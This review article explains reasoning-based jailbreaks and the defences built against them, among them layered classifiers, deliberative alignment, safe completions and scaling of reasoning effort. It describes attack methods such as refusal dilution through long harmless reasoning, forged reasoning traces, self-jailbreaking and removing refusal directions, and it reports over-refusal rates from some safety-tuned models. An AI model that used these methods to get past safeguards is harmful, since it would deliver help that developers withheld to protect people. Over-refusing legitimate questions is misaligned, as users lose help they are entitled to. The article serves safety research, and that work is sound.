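# Reasoning-Based Jailbreaks of Frontier Language Models and Developers' Defences

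## What a reasoning model is and what counts as a jailbreak

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. These steps are its chain of thought, and a saved copy of them is a reasoning trace. OpenAI released the first commercial reasoning model, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics exam with a single attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's earlier model. o1's accuracy kept rising as it used more computation on each problem. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which means that anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines.

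Developers also train these models to withhold certain kinds of help, such as instructions for building weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to withhold. A model can use its chain of thought to check a request against safety rules, but an attacker can try to manipulate that reasoning.

The flagship commercial models of December 2026 are all reasoning models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work; both came out on 17 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares Fable with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Reasoning is no longer optional in at least two of these models. According to their entries in the software directory TrustList, OpenAI's developer interface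 rejects requests to turn reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra, and thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2.

### From prompt to answer

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write the whole process as one line:

$$T, A = M(x, C)$$

Here M is the model, x is the prompt, C is the context (such as the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far), T is the chain of thought and A is the answer. The model produces both T and A one word or part of a word at a time, and each new piece depends on the text before it. If a model is asked how many days separate 20 February from 5 March in a leap year, it may write that February has 29 days, that nine of them remain after the 20th, and that five days of March bring the total to 14. If it had written "February has 28 days" instead, it would probably have answered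 13. A model can catch such a mistake, and o1 was trained to correct its own, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that a model will.

People could get older models to write out reasoning steps by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Reasoning models do this without being asked. Wang, Yu and colleagues point out that reasoning models barely differ in structure from earlier chat models. The difference lies in their training. DeepSeek trained R1 largely with rewards that a simple program can compute, such as a reward for a correct final answer to a mathematics problem. These rewards depend only on the outcome, so the model is free to write whatever steps lead there.

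Users see a model's final answer, but how much of its chain of thought they see depends on the company. Anyone who runs an open-weight model sees the whole chain. OpenAI hid o1's raw chain and showed a summary written by a model. Its reasons included competitive advantage and user experience, but the one that bears on safety is monitoring. OpenAI argued that a chain is useful for spotting trouble only if the model writes it freely, so the company could not train the chain to comply with policy, and it did not want to show users an untrained chain. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for that concern, reviewing tests in which the chain was often less safe than the answer that followed it.

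### One request through a commercial service

A commercial service can apply five layers of protection to a harmless question that is close to a forbidden subject, such as a parent's question about which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

The first safeguard is an input classifier, a type of safety classifier, which is a separate model that scores text and can block it or reroute it to another model. For most applications of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reroutes queries that trip its cybersecurity safeguards to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and queries that trip its biology safeguards to Claude Opus 5. Rerouting is gentler than blocking because a user flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though from a less capable model than the one they chose.

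If the question passes the first layer, it reaches the main model, whose own training is the second. In its chain of thought, the model may reason that the rules forbid help with making toxic gas but allow a warning to a parent. OpenAI trains models to do this with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI (2024) credited the method in o1's system card, the safety document released with the model.

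A chain-of-thought monitor, also a separate model, can read those steps and flag signs of misuse or misbehaviour. Not every request goes through one. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools, looking for misbehaviour by the model. A plain question about cleaning products might never get that scrutiny.

Next, an output classifier scores the finished answer before the parent reads it. OpenAI's clearest description of the two filters is for its image generator. The first checks all input text and images and stops generation if any of them break policy, and the second checks the finished picture and withholds it if it breaks policy.

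Account-level enforcement is slower because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It needs records, so Anthropic by default requires Fable customers to accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. It can also change how the model behaves. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Bans are the most severe measure. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a digest of an OpenAI statement, lists disabling an account, banning the same person's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones.

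OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this kind of stacking "defense in depth", a phrase from security engineering. Stacking can hide a weak layer. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release in several versions that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the outer biology classifiers switched off rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. Versions with full production safeguards refused them all, so testing only the finished service would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the benchmark with the outer classifiers still off.

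Anthropic shows customers the same separation through its product names. It explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model. Fable has the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for access to Mythos.

When someone runs an open-weight model privately, it has no input classifier, chain-of-thought monitor, output classifier or account bans unless that person installs them. Of the five layers, only the model's trained refusals remain, and anyone who has the parameters can weaken those by retraining the model. A company that hosts the same model as a paid service can add its own filters, so a test result from one host may not apply to another.

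### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant whose only rule is never to reveal how a novel ends. A customer asks who committed the murder, and the assistant declines. This is a refusal, a decision not to help with a request the rules forbid. Another customer asks how many pages the last chapter has, and the assistant declines again, apparently because the question mentions the last chapter. This is a false refusal, because the rule allows that question.

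A third customer asks for a quiz on the plot with an answer key, and the assistant names the murderer in the key. The customer has jailbroken the assistant. The damage is small if the request works only for that book. But if the same wording reveals the ending of nearly every novel in the shop, it is a universal jailbreak, a single reusable attack that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because the person who finds one can pass it on to people who lack the skill to find their own.

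Prompt injection has a different victim, the user. A customer asks the assistant to summarise a publisher's web page, and the page contains a hidden line telling AI systems to praise that publisher's books. The assistant follows the line as if the customer had written it. The customer, who did nothing unusual, gets a slanted summary, and no forbidden ending is revealed. Usage of the term varies, and Wang, Liu and colleagues also count instructions that a user types in directly to override the developer's, which brings it close to jailbreaking. Limiting the term to instructions hidden in material the model reads keeps the two problems distinct, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection under separate headings.

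False refusals must be counted separately, because a model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak but be useless. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o failed to comply with 7.6% and o1-preview with 2.4%. o1-preview also resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, so a model can improve on both measures at once. The two goals can still conflict, and developers adjust what their models refuse as they learn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights OpenAI's admission in the system card for those models that it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after resistance to jailbreaks had declined.

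The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests on which the attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a specified judge, either a person or another model. If testers apply an attack to 200 harmful requests and the judge marks 30 of the answers as harmful, the rate is 15%. If the model had already answered 4 of those requests harmfully without the attack, the attack increased the total by at most 26 answers, or 13 percentage points.

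Small changes in how a test is run or scored can change the success rate a lot. If the testers try each request ten times and count it as a success when any attempt works, the 30 successes might become 90, a rate of 45% for the same model and attack. A stricter judge who counts only answers detailed enough to act on might cut the original 30 to 12, or 6%. The choice of requests also matters. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 came out safer than DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, on one set of test requests and less safe on another.

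### What makes a jailbreak reasoning-based

A jailbreak is reasoning-based when it works through the model's intermediate steps. Many successful attacks on reasoning models do not need those steps. Some rely on a change of wording, others on a conversation that moves gradually towards the forbidden subject, and Wang, Liu and colleagues put both in categories separate from what they call "reasoning exploitation". But one of the conversational attacks they list could also count as reasoning exploitation, because it recasts a harmful request as a series of innocent-looking reasoning tasks. Wang, Yu and colleagues doubt that the logic of jailbreaking has changed much, and note that some attacks on reasoning models are harder versions of tricks that already worked on chat models, whose general abilities extended beyond their safety training.

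Still, the reasoning steps do seem to have an effect of their own. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe an experiment in which reasoning models gave less harmful answers to two collections of harmful requests when researchers made them skip or shorten their reasoning. But in experiments that Wang, Liu and colleagues cite, giving models more computation at answering time made prompt injections less likely to succeed. The results may differ because extra steps make a model safer when it uses them to check the request, and less safe when it uses them to work out how to fulfil it. An attacker who uses the chain of thought is trying to get the model to spend its steps on fulfilling the request.

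Reasoning-based jailbreaks work in three known ways. In long reasoning, the model's internal refusal signal weakens as harmless steps fill the context, an effect called refusal dilution. In forged reasoning, the model treats outside text as its own earlier thinking and continues as if it had already judged the request acceptable. In the third, the model's own reasoning may decode a disguised request, or it may excuse the request by inventing an innocent purpose for it. Inventing such a purpose is called self-jailbreaking.

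Attackers also use reasoning models to write jailbreaks, since a model that can work out why one attempt failed can write a better one.

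## Training models to reason about safety rules

Before reasoning models, developers taught refusal mainly by example. People or other models judged answers to harmful and harmless requests, and training pushed the chat model towards the answers that scored well. Developers wrote rules for the judges, but according to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), they used those rules only to produce the judgements, and the model being trained never learned the text of the rules. OpenAI makes the same criticism of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles.

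A model trained only on labelled examples has to infer the rule behind them. OpenAI argues that this wastes data and teaches an inaccurate boundary between allowed and forbidden requests. For example, if most training examples that mention bombs end in a refusal, a model may learn to refuse questions about bath bombs and answer dangerous questions that avoid the word. Chat models also had to answer immediately, without first reasoning about borderline cases.

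Developers could patch the gaps with adversarial training, in which a model practises on attacks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, an OpenAI study, write the aim of such training as

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x)),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here f is the model, x is an input, y is the right response and L measures how wrong the model's response is. Each t is a way of disguising the input without changing the right response, and training minimises the error on the most damaging disguise in the set 𝒯. The weak point is 𝒯, because developers would have to know in advance which disguises attackers will use. Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to whack-a-mole, and quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini as saying of the field, "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten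 years and got nowhere".

### Deliberative alignment step by step

In December 2024, OpenAI published its remedy, which teaches the model the safety rules directly. Training starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has seen no safety data.

OpenAI then needs examples of good safety reasoning. Each practice request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour. OpenAI puts the written rules for that category into the model's standing instructions so that the model can cite and apply them, then gives it the request and records its chain of thought and answer. A judge, another model with access to the rules, scores each example so that OpenAI can filter out the poor ones.

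Next, OpenAI deletes the rules from the examples and trains the model on what is left. Let x be the request, C its ordinary context, s the text of the rules, T the chain of thought and A the answer. The model M first produces

$$T, A = M(x,\, C + s)$$

and then trains to produce the same T and A from x and C alone. The chain still cites the rules, but the prompt no longer contains them, so the model has to learn what they say in order to reproduce the chain. This supervised stage teaches the model both the content of the rules and a habit of consulting them.

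The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers more requests, the same judge scores its responses against the rules, and the scores guide further training. Nobody has to write or label answers by hand. If a policy changes, a developer can generate new examples from the revised text, so Wang and colleagues see the method as a way to keep models in line with evolving policies.

OpenAI illustrates the result of this training with a chain of thought from o1. A user had encoded a request for help hiding payments from the police and added instructions meant to get the model to comply. o1 decoded the message, identified the trick, cited the rule against facilitating wrongdoing and refused.

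The method is in tension with OpenAI's argument that a chain of thought is useful for monitoring only if the model writes it freely, because the supervised stage trains the model on examples that include chains of thought. For GPT-5, a later model, OpenAI limited the pressure on the chain during reinforcement learning by having the reward models score only the prompt and the final answer. Even so, a model trained on thousands of chains that discuss policy may repeat such discussion without using it to decide its answer, and someone reading the chain cannot easily tell the difference.

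### The 2024 results and the first objections

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on XSTest, which measures false refusals, and StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests and known jailbreaks that measures resistance to attack. o1 resisted more attacks than the other models without refusing more harmless requests.

The jailbreak score is stricter than an average across all jailbreaks. For each harmful request, testers apply every jailbreak in the collection and average the safety scores of the least safe 10% of responses. The score is roughly what an attacker would get by knowing beforehand which few jailbreaks work best on each request. Zaremba and colleagues used 35 jailbreaks and 60 requests, so the score for each request depends on the three or four most damaging attacks.

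In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Mowshowitz praised the results but noted that those jailbreaks were designed to beat models without this training. He expected new attacks aimed at o1's chain of thought, and they later appeared. He also worried that, because a model scores the outputs that train the next version, a mistake in the rules or in the judge model's interpretation of them could become more entrenched with each round. He thought the method helps a well-aligned model avoid errors within a written framework, but would also make a badly aligned one more effective at doing the wrong thing.

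*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) accepts that teaching a model to reason from a policy changes the model more deeply than training it to refuse. It attributes the remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model, which predates the safety training.

### From refusal to safe answers

As OpenAI first used it, deliberative alignment still left the model to choose between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a failure of this approach in o3, the successor to o1. They asked o3 for technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks, first in neutral engineering language and then more bluntly. o3 answered the neutral version in full and refused the blunt one, although both requests were for the same information. It had reasoned about the user's apparent intent without adequately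 considering what its answer would enable.

For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the supervised stage but taught the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. It also changed the reward in reinforcement learning to

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. A detailed and dangerous answer might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would earn 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to look for the most useful answer that stays within the rules.

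To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade the answers. The new training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones. The helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark.

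### What developers report about current models

OpenAI still presents reasoning as part of its safety training, writing in the GPT-6 Astra system card that reasoning allows its models to follow specific guidelines and better resist attempts to bypass safety rules. But it attributes much of Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol to new robustness training, which brings back adversarial training on a larger scale, with automated attackers generating attacks for the model to train against. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

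To test whether Astra could resist attacks unlike those it was trained on, OpenAI drew half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra still refused at high rates, although the fixed prompts favour newer models because OpenAI had told the attackers to break earlier ones. A second test used attackers that adapt over a conversation and that also differed from those in training. The model succeeded only if it resisted every attempt. This standard is demanding, because a model that resists each attempt 99% of the time would withstand all of 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time. Astra improved on earlier models in this test too.

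Such gains do not automatically carry over to the next model. Jailbreak resistance declined in GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio also found a gap in biology refusals in an early version of that model, and this gap had not appeared in GPT-6 Astra with the outer classifiers off.

On its alignment blog, OpenAI also compares how well its models follow the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave. GPT-5 Thinking complied 89% of the time and the faster GPT-5 Instant 82%. The gap was smaller for later models, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87% and GPT-5.3 Instant at 84%. These figures are weak evidence about jailbreaks because they cover honesty and quality of work as well as safety, and because the models differ in more than their thinking time.

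Anthropic's reports on its recent models describe results in more detail than the training that produced them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to a high proportion of single harmful requests, and had one of the lowest false-refusal rates of any recent model. Claude Fable 5 also rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic found that its responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects. The company largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in its own chat service, which can be done in a day but protects only services that use those instructions. It planned to address the problem in training for later models.

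### Does more thinking make a model safer?

Giving a model more time to reason about its rules might make it harder to fool. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much reasoning the models did, without training them on the attacks or telling them what form an attack would take.

The simplest tasks were arithmetic and mathematics problems that included a marked block of text for the model to ignore. The attacker controlled that block and tried to make the model answer with 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. The tasks are artificial, but anyone can check whether the attack succeeded. Other tasks involved web pages with planted instructions, misleading images, and requests that broke OpenAI's policies. The attackers ranged from human experts to an automated system that learned from its failures.

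On the mathematics tasks, for any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack success rate approached zero as the models reasoned more. Instructions planted on web pages also stopped working in most settings. In a few cases, a little more reasoning initially helped the attacker, apparently because a model that barely reasons cannot follow the attacker's instruction to multiply its answer by seven. More reasoning also made the models more accurate on ordinary work, whereas many other defences reduce accuracy.

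In a more realistic test, 40 human attackers tried to get o1-preview to break policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm, without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level. The researchers then tested each level against the 80 attacks collected at the other four.

| Reasoning level | Average attempts per successful attack | Attacks from other levels that also worked |
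|---|---|---|
| 5 (most) | 22.6 | 19% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 20% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 21% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 30% |
| 1 (least) | 11.0 | 36% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but direct attacks were about equally hard at the three middle levels. The difference between 21% and 19% in the last column amounts to one or two attacks out of 80. Reasoning did not stop a persistent person at any level, and such a person needed fewer than 23 attempts on average.

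Extra reasoning did little when the rules were unclear, which Zaremba and colleagues compare to giving a judge more time to apply a vague law. The automated attacker kept succeeding on harmful requests within a few attempts, however long the model thought, often by removing any sign of bad intent. The researchers attribute this mostly to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policies, since much of the information had legitimate uses and the policies may have allowed the answers. Simply rewording the harmful requests raised another attack's success rate from under 5% to as much as 25%, but some of the answers counted as harmful contained nothing illegal.

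An attacker can also try to cut the reasoning short. The researchers found an input that made o1-mini think less, which made it easier to fool, although o1-preview resisted it better. Developers can at least detect unusually short reasoning. More reasoning helped on average, but at every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had reasoned longest than in typical cases, perhaps because it was stuck in unproductive loops.

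*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. But longer reasoning made them less robust when an attacker could see the chain of thought, because a longer chain has more places where forbidden material can appear, even if the final answer is a refusal. If each step had an independent 1% chance of revealing something harmful, a chain of 20 steps would do so about 18% of the time and a chain of 200 steps about 87% of the time. Longer reasoning can therefore add more safety when the developer hides the chain, as OpenAI did with o1.

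*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble material the model saw in training. If so, thinking time adds most to models that are already robust, and developers cannot use it in place of adversarial training. That would fit OpenAI's decision to combine both methods in GPT-6 Astra.

### Open methods and their costs

OpenAI's rules, data and judge models are largely private, so academic groups have built their own versions for open-weight models. Wang and colleagues describe SafeChain and STAR-1 as training sets that pair harmful requests with detailed safety reasoning and clear refusals. SafePath instead trains a model to begin its reasoning about a harmful request with a short safety reminder. Wang and colleagues also review an experiment in which simple reasoning examples made models about as safe as elaborate ones did, so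 elaborate examples may not be necessary. Other researchers trained a model by having it play attacker and defender in turn, which made it more robust without a fixed list of attacks.

Safety training can make a model refuse far more harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested SafePath and STAR-1 on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The original model refused 1.6% of the harmless but borderline requests in XSTest, while the STAR-1 version refused 36.4% and the SafePath version 41.2%. Everyday questions would trigger fewer refusals, but a service using such a model would still turn away many legitimate questions about medicine, crime or security.

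*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which appeared in November, suggests that better training can avoid many of these side effects. The method rewards safety reasoning using checks that a program can run, much as DeepSeek rewarded correct mathematics in R1, and mixes harmless requests into the training data. The resulting models kept their ability in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They also refused fewer harmless requests than models trained with any other method in the comparison except SafeChain, while staying highly resistant to harmful ones. The researchers trained a model with 671 billion parameters, to their knowledge the largest reasoning model to receive safety training. Scale may partly explain the contrast with the 7-billion-parameter results, but training only on refusals also gives a model little incentive to learn when not to refuse.

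### What has to go right in the chain

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) treats the idea that deliberation improves safety as a hypothesis, and the effect of jailbreaks on models that think as an open question. Zaremba and colleagues also limit their claims. For a model to respond safely under attack, clear rules must exist, and the model must know them, be able to tell the parts of its input apart, and apply the rules to cases unlike those in training. Their results on thinking time concern only how the model applies the rules.

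A model must notice that a safety rule is relevant before it can apply it. The SafePath and STAR-1 models refused every harmful request that appeared in one piece, but refused less reliably when they had to combine fragments scattered through a long text to work out what the user wanted. Adding safety instructions to the prompt reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. A model can also recognise that a request is harmful and then reason its way into complying, as happens in self-jailbreaking.

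The model must then keep taking the harm into account until it answers. Zaremba and colleagues found that their automated attacker sometimes learned to distract a model with unrelated work, so that the model reasoned at length but not about the policy. In a related problem called refusal dilution, harmless reasoning weakens the internal signal that would lead the model to refuse.

Deliberative alignment also assumes that the model wrote the reasoning it acts on. Training teaches the model to act on the conclusions in its chain of thought, but the model reads that chain as text, alongside the user's message and any documents. If the model cannot tell these apart, an attacker can supply forged reasoning in which the request has already passed the safety check.

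## How long reasoning weakens refusals

A reasoning model may refuse a harmful request when asked directly, yet answer it after a long stretch of harmless reasoning. Zhao, Fu and colleagues reported this weakness in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (October 2025, later revised). They contrasted it with the common view, supported by OpenAI's experiments, that more reasoning makes refusals more reliable.

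The researchers first ran a pilot on s1-32B, a mid-sized open-weight reasoning model. It complied with harmful requests 27% of the time when they cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% with its usual amount of reasoning, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long reasoning. Unlike in the later attack, the model was reasoning about the harmful request itself, so the extra steps may have raised compliance by helping it work out an answer as much as by weakening its refusal. The long-reasoning condition also changed the wording of the prompt, and wording alone can affect how often a model refuses.

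The main experiment tested four commercial models from 2025 on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested the same models against three earlier attacks designed for reasoning models.

| Model (2025) | Attack success rate with long harmless reasoning | Best of the three earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 69% |
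| o4-mini | 94% | 65% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 100% | 66% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 22% |

Claude 4 Sonnet had held up well against the earlier attacks, and that resistance gave it almost no protection here.

Zhao's exact percentages may be off because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the answers, including its own, and automated judges make mistakes. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) compared two automatic methods with human labels on 50 answers from a small reasoning model. A dedicated safety model matched the human labels 86% of the time. A search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" matched them only 68% of the time and missed most of the refusals. Errors on that scale could shift any one of Zhao's figures by many points. But the same judging protocol scored the earlier attacks too, so judge error is unlikely to explain gaps of 29 points or more. Zhao's comparison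 also leaves out the same requests asked plainly, so the rates may include some requests the models would have answered anyway.

Within weeks, Nolan (2025) reported the study in Fortune under the headline *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*. The headline overstates the result. All four targets were reasoning models, so the results cannot show whether chat models would have done better.

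### The refusal direction

To explain the attack, Zhao and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model. As a model reads text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction among these numbers. Researchers find the direction by averaging the activations for many harmful requests, doing the same for many harmless ones, and subtracting:

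$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Dividing r by its own length gives a refusal direction v of length one. The refusal component of an activation h is then the dot product

$$R = h \cdot v = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

which measures how far the activation points towards refusal. In a toy model with only two numbers per activation and v = (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (3, 4) has a refusal component of 5, while (3, −1) has a component of 1. Zhao and colleagues measured R at the last token of the input, where the model is about to write its next word.

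The researchers first tested whether the direction controls refusal in a reasoning model. Removing it from Qwen3-14B's activations raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it while the model read harmless requests cut the share it answered from 94% to 1%. So, at least in this model, the direction causally affects refusal rather than just correlating with it.

### How harmless text could dilute the signal

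Zhao and colleagues then measured R with six lengths of harmless reasoning in the context, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. For harmful requests, R fell in the model's later layers as the reasoning grew. They saw the same pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but the decline was less pronounced. Limited computer memory kept that test to 8,000 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues' explanation, refusal dilution, depends on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. To compute the activation at the current token, the model takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. The words of a harmful request move the result towards refusal, and harmless words move it away. As harmless reasoning fills the context, the request contributes less to the average, and R may fall below the level at which the model refuses.

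A toy calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the harmful request is 50 tokens long and the model attends to every token equally. The request then gets 5% of the attention in a 1,000-token context, 0.5% at 10,000 tokens, and about 0.1% at 47,000.

Real attention is far from equal. A model has many attention heads, small units that each look for different things, and a head gives token t the weight

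$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where s is a score for how well a token matches what the head is looking for. Imagine a head that gives each token of the request 55 times the weight of any other token. It would devote about 74% of its attention to the request in the 1,000-token context and still 5.5% in the 47,000-token one. A head like this keeps the request in view for much longer than the equal-attention figures imply, but a fixed preference eventually loses to enough text. A model could avoid the loss only if its preference for the request grew along with the context.

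The researchers divided the model's attention to the harmful words in a prompt by its attention to the harmless words in the same prompt. In Qwen3-14B, this ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, a drop of about 17%. Attention to the harmful words fell faster than attention to the harmless ones. Spreading attention over a longer text does not fully explain this, because it would have reduced both by the same proportion and left the ratio unchanged.

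The drop is also modest, and memory limits stopped the measurement at 4,000 tokens, whereas R declined over 47,000. The ratio doesn't measure how much attention went to the reasoning itself. To examine that, Zhao and colleagues mapped the attention in ten attacks and found that, as the model began its harmful answer, it attended mostly to the harmless reasoning and very little to the request.

### What the causal tests add

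The falling refusal signal and the shift in attention could both be side effects of something else. To test for a causal link, Zhao and colleagues selected 60 attention heads in the middle and later layers whose attention to the harmful words fell most consistently as reasoning grew. When they switched these heads off, the refusal component flattened, and harmful requests looked the same as harmless ones along that direction. In a smaller comparison, switching off six of the chosen heads weakened the signal more than switching off six random heads did. Among the chosen heads, those in earlier layers mattered more than those in later layers, which suggests that the signal starts to weaken before the model settles on an answer.

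These tests make the explanation much more credible. They measured how R changed when the heads were turned off, while the earlier test measured how answers changed when the whole direction was removed. Together, they link the heads to R and R to refusal, but they don't show that long reasoning defeats refusals this way. The natural next experiment would be to hold R at its short-context level during an attack and see whether the refusals return.

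The account of the mechanism also comes almost entirely from Qwen3-14B, rather than from the four closed commercial models on which the high success rates were measured. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied refusal mainly through activation directions and attention, and that other pathways may contribute.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked GPT-5-mini, another 2025 model, at three settings of reasoning effort, using 50 HarmBench requests. The attack succeeded on 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low and 34 (68%) at high, and chance alone could easily produce differences of that size. If more reasoning always weakened refusals, the attack should have succeeded most often at high effort. Zhao and colleagues reply that effort and length are related but separate controls, and they were unsure how directly the setting governs the length of the reasoning chain. That is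 a fair point, but it also means that the experiment cannot support the claim about length. The attack still worked on most requests at every setting, and raising the effort was not a defence.

### Where in the chain the refusal is lost

Other groups disagree about where refusal fails in reasoning models. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, meaning it was trained on R1's outputs. They compared the model's activations early in the chain of thought when it went on to refuse with those when it went on to comply. The difference gave them a direction they call "caution" because it was strongest where the model wrote about legal or ethical worries.

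Removing this direction raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from about 0 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing it only during the model's reasoning, and not during its final answer, still raised the score to 0.69. Removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt, where refusal seems to be determined in chat models, raised it to only 0.06. The researchers concluded that whether this model refuses is determined mostly during its chain of thought.

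Yamaguchi and colleagues agree with Zhao and colleagues on one important point. If the chain of thought helps settle whether the model refuses, then its contents can change that decision. The details are harder to reconcile, because Zhao and colleagues took their direction from the end of the prompt, and it controlled refusal in Qwen3-14B almost completely. A difference in method may explain this. Yamaguchi and colleagues mainly compared harmful requests that the model refused with ones it answered, while Zhao and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones.

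Yang, Meier and colleagues support that reading. They took the same distilled model that Yamaguchi's group had used, but compared harmful requests with harmless ones, as Zhao's group had. They then pushed the model away from refusal on 100 requests that it normally refused:

- With the model's original, cautious reasoning held in place, it complied with 39%.
- With no reasoning at all, it complied with 70%.
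- When it wrote new reasoning during the push, it complied with 94%.
- When it was given only that new reasoning, with the push removed, it complied with 48%.

So a direction from the end of the prompt can work in this model after all, mainly by changing the reasoning that follows. The experiment also shows that a chain of thought can protect a refusal, since compliance was 39% with the original reasoning and 70% without it. Reasoning can strengthen or undo a refusal depending on its content, so a theory based on length alone is incomplete. Yamaguchi and colleagues similarly observe that a few cautious passages in a chain could be enough to cause a refusal, which a simple average over the whole context would not predict.

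Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, place the failure at the very end of the reasoning. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from a model's activations whether it was heading for a refusal. In poorly protected models, the probe's refusal score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. Better-protected models, including a reasoning version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop. Zhao's main evidence for dilution comes from the Qwen3 family, so dilution probably involves more than this late drop.

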